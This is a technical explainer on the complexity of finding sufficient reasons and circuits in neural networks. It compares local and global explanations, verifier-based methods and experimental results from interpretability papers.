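Finding the smallest local reason for a network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so the global problem on a context is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The global problem is to decide whether there is a set S of at most k features such that any two realistic inputs that agree on S get the same output, so it is also in Σ₂ᵖ. On all inputs, the same problem is only coNP-complete.

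This context is arguably contrived, because only one input in it has the output being explained, so the global explanation is effectively a local one. Simas proved the same classification with a construction in which many inputs have each output. His context includes pairs of inputs that differ in just two features and get different outputs, so a reason must contain at least one of those two features for each pair. He arranges the pairs between two blocks of features, and the smallest set that covers them all is one whole block. The limit k allows one block out of every two, so choosing blocks amounts to choosing truth values for some of a formula's variables. The remaining inputs test whether the formula is true for every setting of the other variables. Simas extends the result to data distributions in which some combinations have probability zero.

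The short construction also works for decision trees. To build the recognizer, we copy the tree for f and make it accept at every leaf whose output differs from x's. At the leaf that x reaches, we add tests for the features not yet tested, so that the tree accepts only x there. Every other leaf rejects. The recognizer has at most n more tests than the tree for f. The smallest global reason on its context is the smallest local reason at x, which is NP-hard to find.

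The tree problem is also in NP. We can combine the model and the recognizer into one tree whose leaves carry the labels 0, 1 or "unrealistic". To check a set S, we compare every leaf labeled 0 with every leaf labeled 1. For trees, finding the smallest global reason therefore goes from polynomial time to NP-complete.

When the recognizer is a neural network, explaining even a decision tree or a linear classifier globally is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The proof uses a tree or linear classifier that outputs 1 only on x, together with the recognizer from the construction for networks. This model's global reasons on the context are the network's local reasons at x.

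The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists:

| Model and recognizer | One output, all inputs | Whole model, all inputs | One output, realistic inputs | Whole model, realistic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, network recognizer | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Decision tree, tree recognizer | NP-complete | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
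| Decision tree, network recognizer | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Linear classifier, network recognizer | P | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Considering only realistic inputs removes the global advantage for networks and trees. It also removes the local advantage for linear classifiers if a network defines the context.

Deciding whether a feature is redundant also gets harder on a context. A feature can then belong to some minimal global reasons and not to others, as all six features do in the four-row dataset. By the same construction, deciding whether a feature belongs to any minimal global reason on a context is at least as hard as deciding whether it is redundant for one output.

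### What greedy deletion still finds

A global reason on a context stays a reason when we add features, so greedy deletion still finds a subset-minimal one with one check per feature. This takes polynomial time on a dataset, or when the model and its recognizer are both trees. When both are networks, each check is coNP-complete, and a verification program has to search over pairs of realistic inputs, using two copies of the model and two of the recognizer.

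*Two forms of dependence in propositional logic* (Lang and Marquis, 1998) describes the same procedure for finding which variables determine the value of another, given a set of known constraints. One of its examples is a circuit with inputs a, b and c and three further signals. Signal p is on when a or b is on, q is on when exactly one of b and c is on, and r is on when exactly one of p and q is on. Apart from q itself, three minimal sets determine q: {b,c}, {p,r} and {a,b,r}. If greedy deletion drops p and then c, it ends with {a,b,r}, although two signals would have been enough.

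Lang and Marquis showed that checking whether a set determines a variable is coNP-complete in general. Their greedy algorithm runs in polynomial time if every constraint is a rule such as "if A and B, then C" or "A and B never occur together". The lender's model and its website fit this form because applicants with debts and no income are rejected, rejected applicants have debts and no income, and nobody without an income applies online.

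The order of deletion can matter much more than in the circuit. The model from Cooper and Amgoud outputs feature 101, which in realistic inputs shows whether at least 50 of the other 100 features are 1. One output can have an enormous number of minimal reasons, but the whole model has only two on realistic inputs, {101} and the set of all the other 100 features. For each of those 100 features, two realistic inputs differ only in that feature and feature 101, so a reason for the whole model that leaves out feature 101 must include all the others. Greedy deletion returns those 100 features if it tries to delete feature 101 first, and only feature 101 if it tries that feature last.

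Checking each feature once still finds the features that belong to every global reason. Feature i is one of them exactly when two realistic inputs differ only in i and get different outputs. These features make up the smallest global reason when all inputs count, but when only realistic inputs count, they may be just part of it, or there may be no such features, as in the four-row dataset.

On a dataset, greedy addition builds a reason by repeatedly adding the feature that appears on the most lists not yet covered. With M lists, the result is at most 1 + ln M times as large as the smallest reason. Simas ran the method on all 7,773 collections of lists with up to five features in which no list contains another. With four features or fewer, it always found a smallest reason, and with five, its worst result was three features where two were enough.

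Bassan and colleagues claim a logarithmic lower bound for datasets with dependent features, but it concerns contrastive reasons and its proof has a gap. For strict sufficient reasons, the construction behind the four-row dataset gives such a bound directly. It turns m lists into m + 1 rows, and the global reasons are exactly the sets that include a feature from every list. An algorithm that always approximated the smallest global reason to within much less than a factor of ln m would therefore do the same for the hitting set problem, which is impossible unless every problem in NP has an algorithm that takes only slightly more than polynomial time.

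The guarantee is weaker for the whole model than for one output. In a dataset of 1,000 inputs, half with each output, explaining one output involves at most 500 lists, and the factor is about 7. Explaining the model on the whole dataset involves up to 250,000 lists, one for each pair of inputs with different outputs, and the factor is about 13.

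## Is a circuit for one input easier to find than a circuit for all inputs?

The explanations so far consist of input features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, look for circuits instead. A circuit is a set of the network's internal components that reproduces the network's output after we remove or overwrite the other components. The smallest circuit is easier to find for one input than for all inputs, as long as we set the removed components to a fixed value such as zero. This is the opposite of the result for the smallest sufficient reason of a neural network, which is harder to find for one input.

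### One run or every input

Let $f_C$ be the network f with every unit outside C set to zero. The input and output units always stay. C is a local sufficient circuit at x if

$$f_C(x) = f(x),$$

and a global sufficient circuit if this equation holds for every x.

The lender's network has one hidden unit, which is on only for applicants the lender rejects. If we set it to zero, the network approves everyone. So the smallest circuit for the approved applicant (1,1,0) has no hidden units, but a circuit for the rejected applicant (1,0,0) or for all applicants needs the hidden unit.

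Testing a local circuit takes one run of the full network and one run of the circuit, because the units outside the circuit are always set to zero. Testing a local sufficient reason is coNP-complete for networks, because the output must stay the same for every combination of values that the features outside the reason can take.

Testing a circuit becomes coNP-complete when it has to work on all inputs. For any formula, we can build a network that outputs 1 minus the value of a unit computing "not the formula", as the lender's network does for "(not x₁) or x₂". The circuit without that unit always outputs 1, so it matches the network on every input exactly when the formula is always true.

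For circuits of this kind, a program that finds global circuits can also find local ones. To explain the run on x, we disconnect the network from its inputs and fix each input unit at its value in x. Every input now produces the same run, so the global circuits of the new network are the local circuits of the old one at x. In the worst case, finding a global circuit is therefore at least as hard as finding a local one. This argument doesn't work for features, because a network that ignores its inputs has the empty set as its global sufficient reason.

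Global feature sets were easy to find because only one minimal set exists, but there can also be more than one minimal global circuit. Suppose the lender's network had two copies of its hidden unit and approved an applicant only when 1 minus the sum of the copies is positive. Either copy alone would be enough to reject the right applicants, so there are two minimal global circuits with no hidden units in common. The two copies always have the same value, like two features that agree in every realistic input. Since all the units in a network compute their values from the same input, most combinations of unit values never occur, even when every combination of feature values does.

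### The smallest circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies many such questions for ReLU networks by difficulty. Deciding whether a circuit with at most k units exists is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs.

| Is there an explanation of at most k elements? | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
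| Sufficient reason (features) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Sufficient circuit (units) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The local problem is in NP because we can check whether a proposed circuit works with one run. The proof of hardness uses the clique problem, which asks whether a drawing of dots joined by lines contains k dots that are all joined to one another. The proof builds a network with one input unit, a unit for each dot, a unit for each line and an output unit. The dot units copy the input. A line unit is on when the units for both of its ends are on, and the output is 1 when at least k(k − 1)/2 line units are on.

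For k = 3, a circuit that outputs 1 needs three line units and the dot units at their ends. Three lines have just three dots at their ends only when they form a triangle, so an eight-unit circuit that outputs 1 (three lines, three dots, the input and the output) exists exactly when the drawing contains a triangle. The network has only two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and on input 0 the network and all its circuits output 0, so all the difficulty comes from choosing the units.

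To show that the global problem is harder still, Adolfi and colleagues start from a formula that lists alternatives and is always true, such as "x₁, or not x₁, or (x₂ and x₃)". Deciding whether some k of the alternatives are enough to keep the formula always true is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In this example, the first two are enough. The network has a pair of units for each alternative, plus an extra unit that forces every global circuit to keep all the units that read the variables. A circuit can then save units only by dropping alternatives, and it works on all inputs exactly when the remaining alternatives still form a formula that is always true. For a single input, it would be enough to keep one alternative that is true on that input.

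The difference between the classes matters in practice because an NP-complete problem can be translated efficiently into a single logical formula, and a SAT solver can then search for values that make the formula true. Under standard assumptions, no such efficient translation exists for the global problem.

Adolfi and colleagues also suggest that the gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the inputs that researchers tested but not on others. The lender's circuit without hidden units is a small example, since it matches the network for three quarters of all applicants. But a circuit chosen to match a few inputs may not match the rest, even where the global circuit would be easy to find. The complexity result explains only why we can't expect an efficient search for small local circuits to extend to all inputs.

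### Other circuit queries

For most other queries, the exact difficulty of the global version is unknown. For each global problem, the table lists the smallest complexity class known to contain it and, separately, its proven hardness.

| Query | One input | All inputs: contained in | All inputs: at least as hard as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this circuit reproduce the output? | P | coNP | coNP |
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k units? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ |
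| Can removing at most k units change the output? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ | NP |
| Can overwriting at most k units with their values at y produce y's output? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ | NP |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k units from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP | coNP |
| How many sufficient circuits have at most k units? | #P-complete | | #P |

The global versions of the third and fourth queries require one set of units to produce the effect at every input. They therefore have the Σ₂ᵖ form "there is a set such that for every input", but the hardness proofs show only that they are NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues conjecture that the gap between local and global queries extends to these two as well. If removing the units only had to change the output at *some* input, the global removal query would be in NP, because a set of units and one input would be enough to verify a "yes"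 answer.

Their proof for overwriting needs a repair. It alters the network so that the units to be overwritten ignore the input, but then those units have the same values at y as on every other input, so overwriting them changes nothing. The proof can instead use the unaltered network from the local proof, which already works for all inputs. Overwriting in that network turns units off, and the hardest input is the one where all of them are on, which is also the input in the local proof.

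The paper's table puts the global version of the fifth query in Π₂ᵖ. The entry here is lower because one input and a set of k units are enough to show that the answer is no. This query is therefore equally hard for one input and for all inputs.

The paper's text describes both the local and global counting problems as #P-complete, but its table lists the global one only as #P-hard. The table's classification is safer, because membership in #P requires a fast check of each item counted, and checking a global circuit is coNP-complete.

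### Four grades of minimality

The smallest circuit is hard to find even for one input, so Adolfi and colleagues propose looking for quasi-minimal circuits, which work but contain at least one known unit whose removal breaks them. Finding one for a single input takes polynomial time. We put the units in any order and consider the circuits left after removing the first unit, the first two, and so on. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more unit breaks the circuit. Binary search finds such a point in a network of 1,000 units with about ten tests.

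Ten tests are also enough to find a quasi-minimal circuit for all inputs, but each test is now a coNP-complete problem. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether another method could find such a circuit in polynomial time. Quasi-minimality is a weak guarantee in either case, because the whole network is quasi-minimal if at least one of its units is necessary.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, place two further grades between quasi-minimal and smallest. Their example has two yes/no inputs and six components, and its output is 1 when an odd number of the components are 1 (an operation called XOR):

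- v₁ equals x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁
- v₄ and v₅ are both 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1
- v₆ is always 0

The equal pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as working here if it does so on all four inputs.

| Grade | What breaks the circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing a certain component | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
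| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components | {v₂, v₄} |
| Smallest | (No working circuit has fewer components) | {v₁} |

Removing v₂ from {v₁, v₂, v₃} leaves v₃ with nothing to cancel it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works. (Hadad and colleagues give the first five components as their quasi-minimal example, but removing any one of those breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal too.)

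For strict sufficient reasons, locally minimal and subset-minimal mean the same thing, because a reason stays sufficient when features are added. But a circuit can stop working when a component is added, as when {v₁} works and {v₁, v₂} doesn't. Greedy deletion can therefore stop too early. Starting from all six components, it can remove only v₆, which leaves five components when v₁ alone would be enough.

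Greedy deletion doesn't do much better on a single input either. At (0,1), v₁, v₄ and v₅ are 1 and the others are 0. Any one of these three would be enough alone, but deletion stops with all three because removing one leaves an even number of 1s. However, more circuits work for a single input than for all inputs. For example, {v₄} works at (0,1) but fails at (1,0), where v₄ is 1 and the network outputs 0.

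### Between one input and all inputs

A circuit that works on one image may fail on an almost identical one. A circuit for all possible images would have to match the network even on noise. Hadad and colleagues look for circuits between these extremes, guaranteed to stay within a tolerance δ of the network's output on a continuous neighborhood of given inputs.

The first guarantee concerns the input. The removed components keep fixed values, usually zero, and the circuit has to match the network for every input z in the neighborhood:

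$$\text{for every } z \text{ near } x:\quad |f_C(z) - f(z)| \leq \delta.$$

The second guarantee concerns the values that replace the removed components. Zero may be a value that a component never has when the network runs normally, so researchers often overwrite components with their average or with their values on another input. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to withstand a whole range of such values. The circuit runs on x, while the other components take the values they have when the network runs on z:

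$$\text{for every } z \text{ near } x:\quad |f_C(x \mid \text{other components from } z) - f(x)| \leq \delta.$$

This brings a "for every" back into the question about a single input. For the lender's applicant (1,1,0), the circuit without the hidden unit passes the test when that unit is set to zero. It fails if z can be any applicant, because the hidden unit's value for a rejected applicant turns the approval into a rejection.

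Under the second guarantee, the smallest circuit can be harder to find for one input than for all inputs, as with features. Suppose the only components we count are units that each copy one input feature, z can be any input, and the outputs have to match exactly. A circuit is then a set of features. It passes the test at x exactly when it is a local sufficient reason, and at every x exactly when it is a global one, so for yes/no features the smallest circuit is harder to find for one input. The result that one input is easier therefore depends on giving the removed components fixed values. Hadad and colleagues do not determine the complexity of their queries in general.

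To check either guarantee, they use a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network's output for every input in a region. Verifiers expect one network, and here there are two, the original and the circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore build a doubled network:

1. For the first guarantee, the original and a copy read the same input z. In the copy, the components outside the circuit are constants. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.
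2. For the second guarantee, the original reads z and the copy reads x. Each component outside the circuit in the copy takes its value from the same component in the original. The verifier tries to prove that the copy's output stays within δ of f(x).

Checking both guarantees at once takes three linked networks: the circuit, a copy of the original network that supplies the replacement values, and a second copy that supplies the output for comparison.

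### Certified circuits in small networks

Hadad and colleagues ran greedy deletion on four small image networks. The components were single units in the digit classifier and filters in the other three networks. A filter is a group of units that apply the same weights across the image. Each circuit had to explain three images, which came from the same class in the three classification tasks. One version of the search tested each deletion only on those three images. The other accepted a deletion only if the verifier could certify the circuit on the neighborhoods of all three images. In a neighborhood, each input value can shift by up to ε. Both versions set the removed components to zero. The verifier then checked the finished circuits from both.

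| Network | Components | ε | Tested on images only: average size | Share certified afterwards | Certified search: average size | Certified search: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 units | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
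| Runway images for taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The searches that tested only the images took less than half a second on average. All the circuits from the certified search hold on their neighborhoods because the search never accepted a deletion without a proof. This guarantee added only one to three components on average. The shares leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

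The price rises as the neighborhood grows. Here are the results for the digit classifier, with both guarantees:

| ε | Certified on nearby inputs: average size | Certified against overwriting: average size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 14.5 | 11.3 |
| 0.01 | 15.8 | 17.0 |
| 0.05 | 28.8 | 23.2 |

The two columns use different tolerances, 2.0 and 0.5, so only the trend within each is comparable. At ε = 0.05, a circuit that works near three images of one digit already needs 28.8 of the 34 units, and the search takes 28 minutes. None of the circuits found by testing images alone could be certified at that neighborhood size. The certified circuits contained nearly all the units of the circuits found by testing, plus about 16 more. A circuit for every possible image could hardly be much smaller than the whole network, so a user would learn little from it.

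The second column starts lower because overwriting the removed units changes almost nothing when z is very close to x. If z could only be x, the replacement values would be the original ones, and the empty circuit would pass. At ε = 0.005, the certified circuits have 11.3 units, while the circuits found by setting removed units to zero have 19.9. At this ε, zero is a more disruptive replacement than any value the verifier has to cover.

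The usual replacements still don't guarantee much about the range. At the main settings, between 38% and 58% of the circuits that the search found with zeros withstood overwriting from the whole neighborhood, as did between 33% and 63% of those found with average values. These percentages leave out the 31% of CIFAR-10 circuits on which the verifier ran out of time when it checked them afterwards. The certified circuits were about the same size, but finding one took an average of 3 minutes for the runway network and 90 minutes for CIFAR-10.

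Requiring both guarantees can also keep greedy deletion from getting stuck. A component added to the circuit computes its own value instead of taking one from z. If some z in the neighborhood produces both that value and the replacement values of the components still outside the circuit, the test of the smaller circuit already covered this case, so the larger circuit passes too. When this always holds, adding a component never makes a passing circuit fail, and greedy deletion ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove this for neighborhoods in which every such mixture of values comes from a single input.

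That condition is very hard to meet. In a fully connected network, the first hidden layer determines the second. A mixture that takes the first layer from one input and the second from another can come from a single input only if the second layer has the same values for both inputs. The condition therefore fails for the digit classifier unless its second layer stays constant throughout the neighborhood.

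Hadad and colleagues also used the digit classifier to test how close greedy deletion comes to the smallest circuit, on 50 single images. They searched for sets of up to three units that break the full network when overwritten. If adding units never spoils a circuit, every working circuit must include a unit from each of these sets, so the size of the smallest collection that does so is a lower limit on circuit size. No circuit in the experiment was smaller than this limit, and some circuits from greedy deletion matched it. Without the condition on mixtures, though, a match doesn't prove that the circuit is the smallest.

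## What can be computed on trained networks?

Finding a certified circuit in a digit classifier with 34 units took ten minutes on average, and the networks people use every day can have billions of weights. Complexity classes describe how the worst-case time grows across a whole family of models, so they don't predict the time for a single network. For example, if a fixed network takes 784 yes/no pixels as input, a table of 2⁷⁸⁴ rows would answer every query about it in a constant number of steps.

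### What the classes rule out

A hardness result means that no fast method works for every network in the family, so a method that works on most trained networks doesn't contradict it. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues extended the hardness of finding a smallest local reason to networks with continuous inputs. They also proved that finding a reason within a factor close to √n of the smallest size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. They note, however, that these limits don't directly apply to the running time of heuristics.

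The results also assume that certain complexity classes differ. For decision trees, the gap between the smallest local and the smallest global reason assumes only P ≠ NP. For neural networks, it assumes NP ≠ coNP, which is stronger because P = NP would make NP and coNP equal. This assumption implies that Σ₂ᵖ and coNP differ, because NP lies inside Σ₂ᵖ and would equal coNP if it also lay inside coNP.

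Both assumptions imply only that NP-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time, not how long they take. To estimate the time, theorists used the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps, for some fixed ε > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables.

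The exponential time hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation in late October 2026, which Lance Fortnow reported that week in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another, which an internal model found and which has a computer-checked proof. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than $n$, and the algorithm also counts the solutions.

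The completeness results in this field still hold because they don't depend on the hypothesis, but the further claim that these problems need fully exponential time loses its support. The new algorithms are still very far from polynomial. Aaronson (2026) estimates that OpenAI's takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time, which for a million variables divides the exponent by only about four. The approximation results that rule out algorithms taking slightly more than polynomial time are therefore also unaffected.

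The new algorithms also do not make explanations faster to compute. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm only does exhaustive search on formulas with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store a formula on which the algorithm beats exhaustive search.

### What a verifier does

Most practical work uses neural network verifiers. A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a rule for which outputs count as failures. It tries to prove that no allowed input leads to a failure, or to find one that does. To check whether S is a sufficient reason at x, we allow the inputs that agree with x on S and count any change of class as a failure.

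The simplest kind of proof pushes ranges of values through the network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give an example with three features between 0 and 1, three hidden units and two classes. At the input (0,1,1) the scores are 15 and 46, so the network chooses class 2. To check {2,3}, we let the first feature vary over its whole range:

1. The first two hidden units can then take values from 3 to 5, and the third from 6 to 7.
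2. The first class adds up the hidden values with weights 2, 1 and 1, so its score lies between 15 and 22.
3. The same calculation for the second class gives a score between 46 and 55.

The lowest score of class 2 is higher than the highest score of class 1, so {2,3} is a sufficient reason.

If the ranges overlap, the proof fails, but the set may still be sufficient, because the scores may never take those values together. An exact verifier for ReLU networks then splits the problem into cases by whether each undecided unit is on or off, and within each case the network is linear. A hundred undecided units give up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases. If the inputs stay very close to x, the ranges already determine whether most units are on or off, which is one reason practical methods let the free features move only by a small ε. A reason found this way guarantees the output only in that neighborhood.

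### Counting the calls

We can compare explanations by how many calls to a verifier they take:

| Explanation of a network with n features | Verifier calls | What each call has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| One subset-minimal local reason | n | One copy of the network, with some features fixed |
| The smallest global reason | n | Two copies of the network, on all inputs |
| A smallest local reason | No polynomial number known | One copy of the network, with some features fixed |

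Greedy deletion accounts for the first row. Finding the smallest local reason by trying every set would take 2ⁿ verifier calls, and Bassan and colleagues, in their 2024 comparison, describe an exponential number as unavoidable. Σ₂ᵖ-completeness doesn't prove that. If the complexity classes differ as expected, it rules out a polynomial-time method that uses the verifier, but the number of calls needed could still be between polynomial and exponential.

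A search can also use failed calls to find a smallest reason. Each failed call produces an input that changes the output, which gives a list of features, at least one of which must be in the reason. The search then proposes a smallest set that includes a feature from every list collected so far. The first proposal that passes the check is a smallest reason, because any smaller set would miss at least one list. The search may need only a few dozen lists for some networks but exponentially many for others.

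A global reason needs fewer verifier calls, but each call is larger and can't be limited to a neighborhood where most units' states are fixed.

### Proven reasons for single images

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* aims for subset-minimal local reasons. It speeds up greedy deletion by running most of the checks on a smaller network, built by merging units with similar values. Each merged unit has a range that covers the values of all the units it replaces, so the smaller network's output ranges always contain the original's scores. A reason that passes the check on the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original.

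In the example with three hidden units, merging all three gives the classes scores of 12 to 28 and 31 to 59 when features 2 and 3 are fixed, so {2,3} still passes. Feature 3 alone is also sufficient, but this can't be proved from the merged network because the ranges, now 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, overlap. The method then splits some of the merged units. With only the first two units merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, so feature 3 passes.

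When a check fails, the method looks for an input that makes the smaller network fail and runs the original network on it. If the original's output changes too, the feature has to stay in the reason. Otherwise the method refines the smaller network, which starts with 10% of the units, by adding another 10% and tries again.

Bassan and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers. The digit classifier has seven hidden layers of 200 units each. The other two combine convolutional and fully connected layers. Each pixel counts as one feature, even in color images.

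| Images | Pixels | ε | Average time, original network only | Average time, with merging | Time limit | Size at the limit, original only | Size at the limit, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 0.01 | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 100 seconds | 409 | 204 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 0.001 | 31 minutes | 20 minutes | 1,000 seconds | 449 | 308 |
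| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1,024 | 0.01 | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 10,000 seconds | 502 | 231 |

Both searches end with the same reason if given unlimited time. The sizes are averages, and sizes for individual images vary a lot, especially for the two color datasets.

Two popular tools, Anchors and SIS, search for sufficient sets by sampling, without proving that the sets are sufficient. On the same networks, at most 25% of the sets they returned were sufficient, and at most 3% were for CIFAR-10. However, Anchors took about a second or less per image, while finding a provably sufficient set took minutes or hours.

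The reasons are guaranteed to be sufficient. The guarantee that they are minimal assumes that the verifier can always determine whether a pixel is safe to remove. Two of the three networks use smooth units instead of ReLU units, and for smooth units the verifier works with bounds. If the bounds are too loose, a pixel may stay in the reason only because the verifier couldn't prove that it was safe to remove.

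The reasons are also large, even though the neighborhoods are small. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the free pixels of a digit can change by at most 0.01, yet the search kept about a quarter of all pixels.

### Networks that output their own reasons

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* replaces the search with training. The network outputs a class and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features with numbers of at least 0.5 form the reason. Each training input goes through the network twice, the second time with new values for the features outside the reason. The training penalizes wrong classes, changes of class in the second pass, and large reasons.

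For images, the new values come from an adversarial attack, a search for small changes that alter the output, with each pixel moving by at most 0.12. The reasons are local, and no verifier checks them. Instead, Bassan and colleagues measured how often the class stayed the same on test images under attack:

| Images (type of network) | Average size of the reason | Share that withstood the attack | Change in accuracy |
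|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (plain feed-forward) | 1.4% of the input | 99.3% | +0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet18) | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 points |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 points |

Computing a reason takes about a ten-thousandth of a second or less, because it is computed along with the prediction. ResNet50 is also much larger than any network in the verifier experiments.

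The text experiments used versions of the language model BERT. In movie reviews, the reasons covered 29% of the words on average, and replacing the other words with a blank marker left the prediction unchanged 98% of the time. When random words replaced the others, the reasons covered 50% of the words, and the prediction stayed the same 96% of the time. Accuracy fell by less than one point in both cases.

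A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof that a reason is sufficient. In these experiments, 97.5% of the reasons that Anchors gave for digits withstood the attack, but in the verifier experiments at most a quarter of its reasons were sufficient, even in a neighborhood twelve times narrower. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the networks were different, but the gap is grounds for not treating 99.3% as a guarantee.

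The small sizes don't contradict the hardness results, because the reasons aren't guaranteed to be the smallest or even subset-minimal. The sizes also depend on how heavily the training penalizes large reasons. The method can't explain an existing network because it has to train the network to produce reasons.

### Smallest reasons for additive networks

A neural additive model is an additive model in which small networks compute the features' scores. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find a smallest local reason for such a model, again within a neighborhood of the input. The method resembles the greedy calculation for linear classifiers, but each feature's worst score is now the minimum output of a small network, which is hard to compute exactly.

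For each feature, the verifier narrows down an interval that contains the minimum, and stops once the intervals are precise enough to rank the features. The verifier calls can run in parallel, and each one involves a network with a single input. A smallest reason then consists of the top features in the ranking, and binary search finds how many. The number of calls on the whole model grows only with the logarithm of n, and is about ten for 1,000 features.

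The tests used three datasets of medical and credit records. Greedy deletion served as the comparison, with the features either in a fixed order or sorted so that it tried the least sensitive ones first:

| Dataset | Ranked search | Greedy deletion, fixed order | Greedy deletion, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 seconds | 16.6 features, 635 seconds | 16.3 features, 637 seconds |
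| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 seconds | 12.4 features, 474 seconds | 3.8 features, 408 seconds |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 seconds | 15.6 features, 146 seconds | 9.5 features, 250 seconds |

The ranked search always gives a smallest reason, while greedy deletion can return one four times as large. On CREDIT, though, greedy deletion found reasons of nearly the same size when it sorted by sensitivity. On FICO HELOC, the ranked search was slower than both versions of greedy deletion, so fewer calls on the whole model didn't always mean less time.

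Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. Sampling took five to seven seconds and gave smaller reasons, but only 31% of them were sufficient on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC. A small network's output can have a narrow dip between two sample points, and one missed dip is enough to make a reason insufficient.

### The global reason of an image classifier

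Neither these three papers nor the 2024 comparison computes a global sufficient reason for a trained network. For an image classifier, that reason would probably include every pixel, or all 784 for handwritten digits.

A pixel belongs to the smallest global reason if changing it alone ever changes the class. To find such a case, take two images from different classes and blend one gradually into the other. At some point the output switches, and there the scores of two classes are equal. Nudging a single pixel up or down from that point tips the balance one way or the other, unless the difference between the two scores has a slope of exactly zero in that pixel. The two nudged images differ in only one pixel and get different classes. (The pixel needs room to move both ways, so the blend shouldn't contain pure black or white.)

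One run of backpropagation gives the gradients for all pixels, so a single blended image could show that nearly every pixel matters, without any verifier calls. Only the pixels for which no such image is found would need a proof.

Even the pixels at the edge of the digit images probably belong to the global reason, although they are black in every training image. Training changes a pixel's weights in proportion to the pixel's value, so if black is encoded as zero, the edge pixels' weights keep their random starting values unless training also shrinks all weights. A global reason must also cover images with bright edges, and these weights will decide the class of some of them.

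Restricting the explanation to realistic images would remove such pixels, but one call per feature might then miss the smallest reason.
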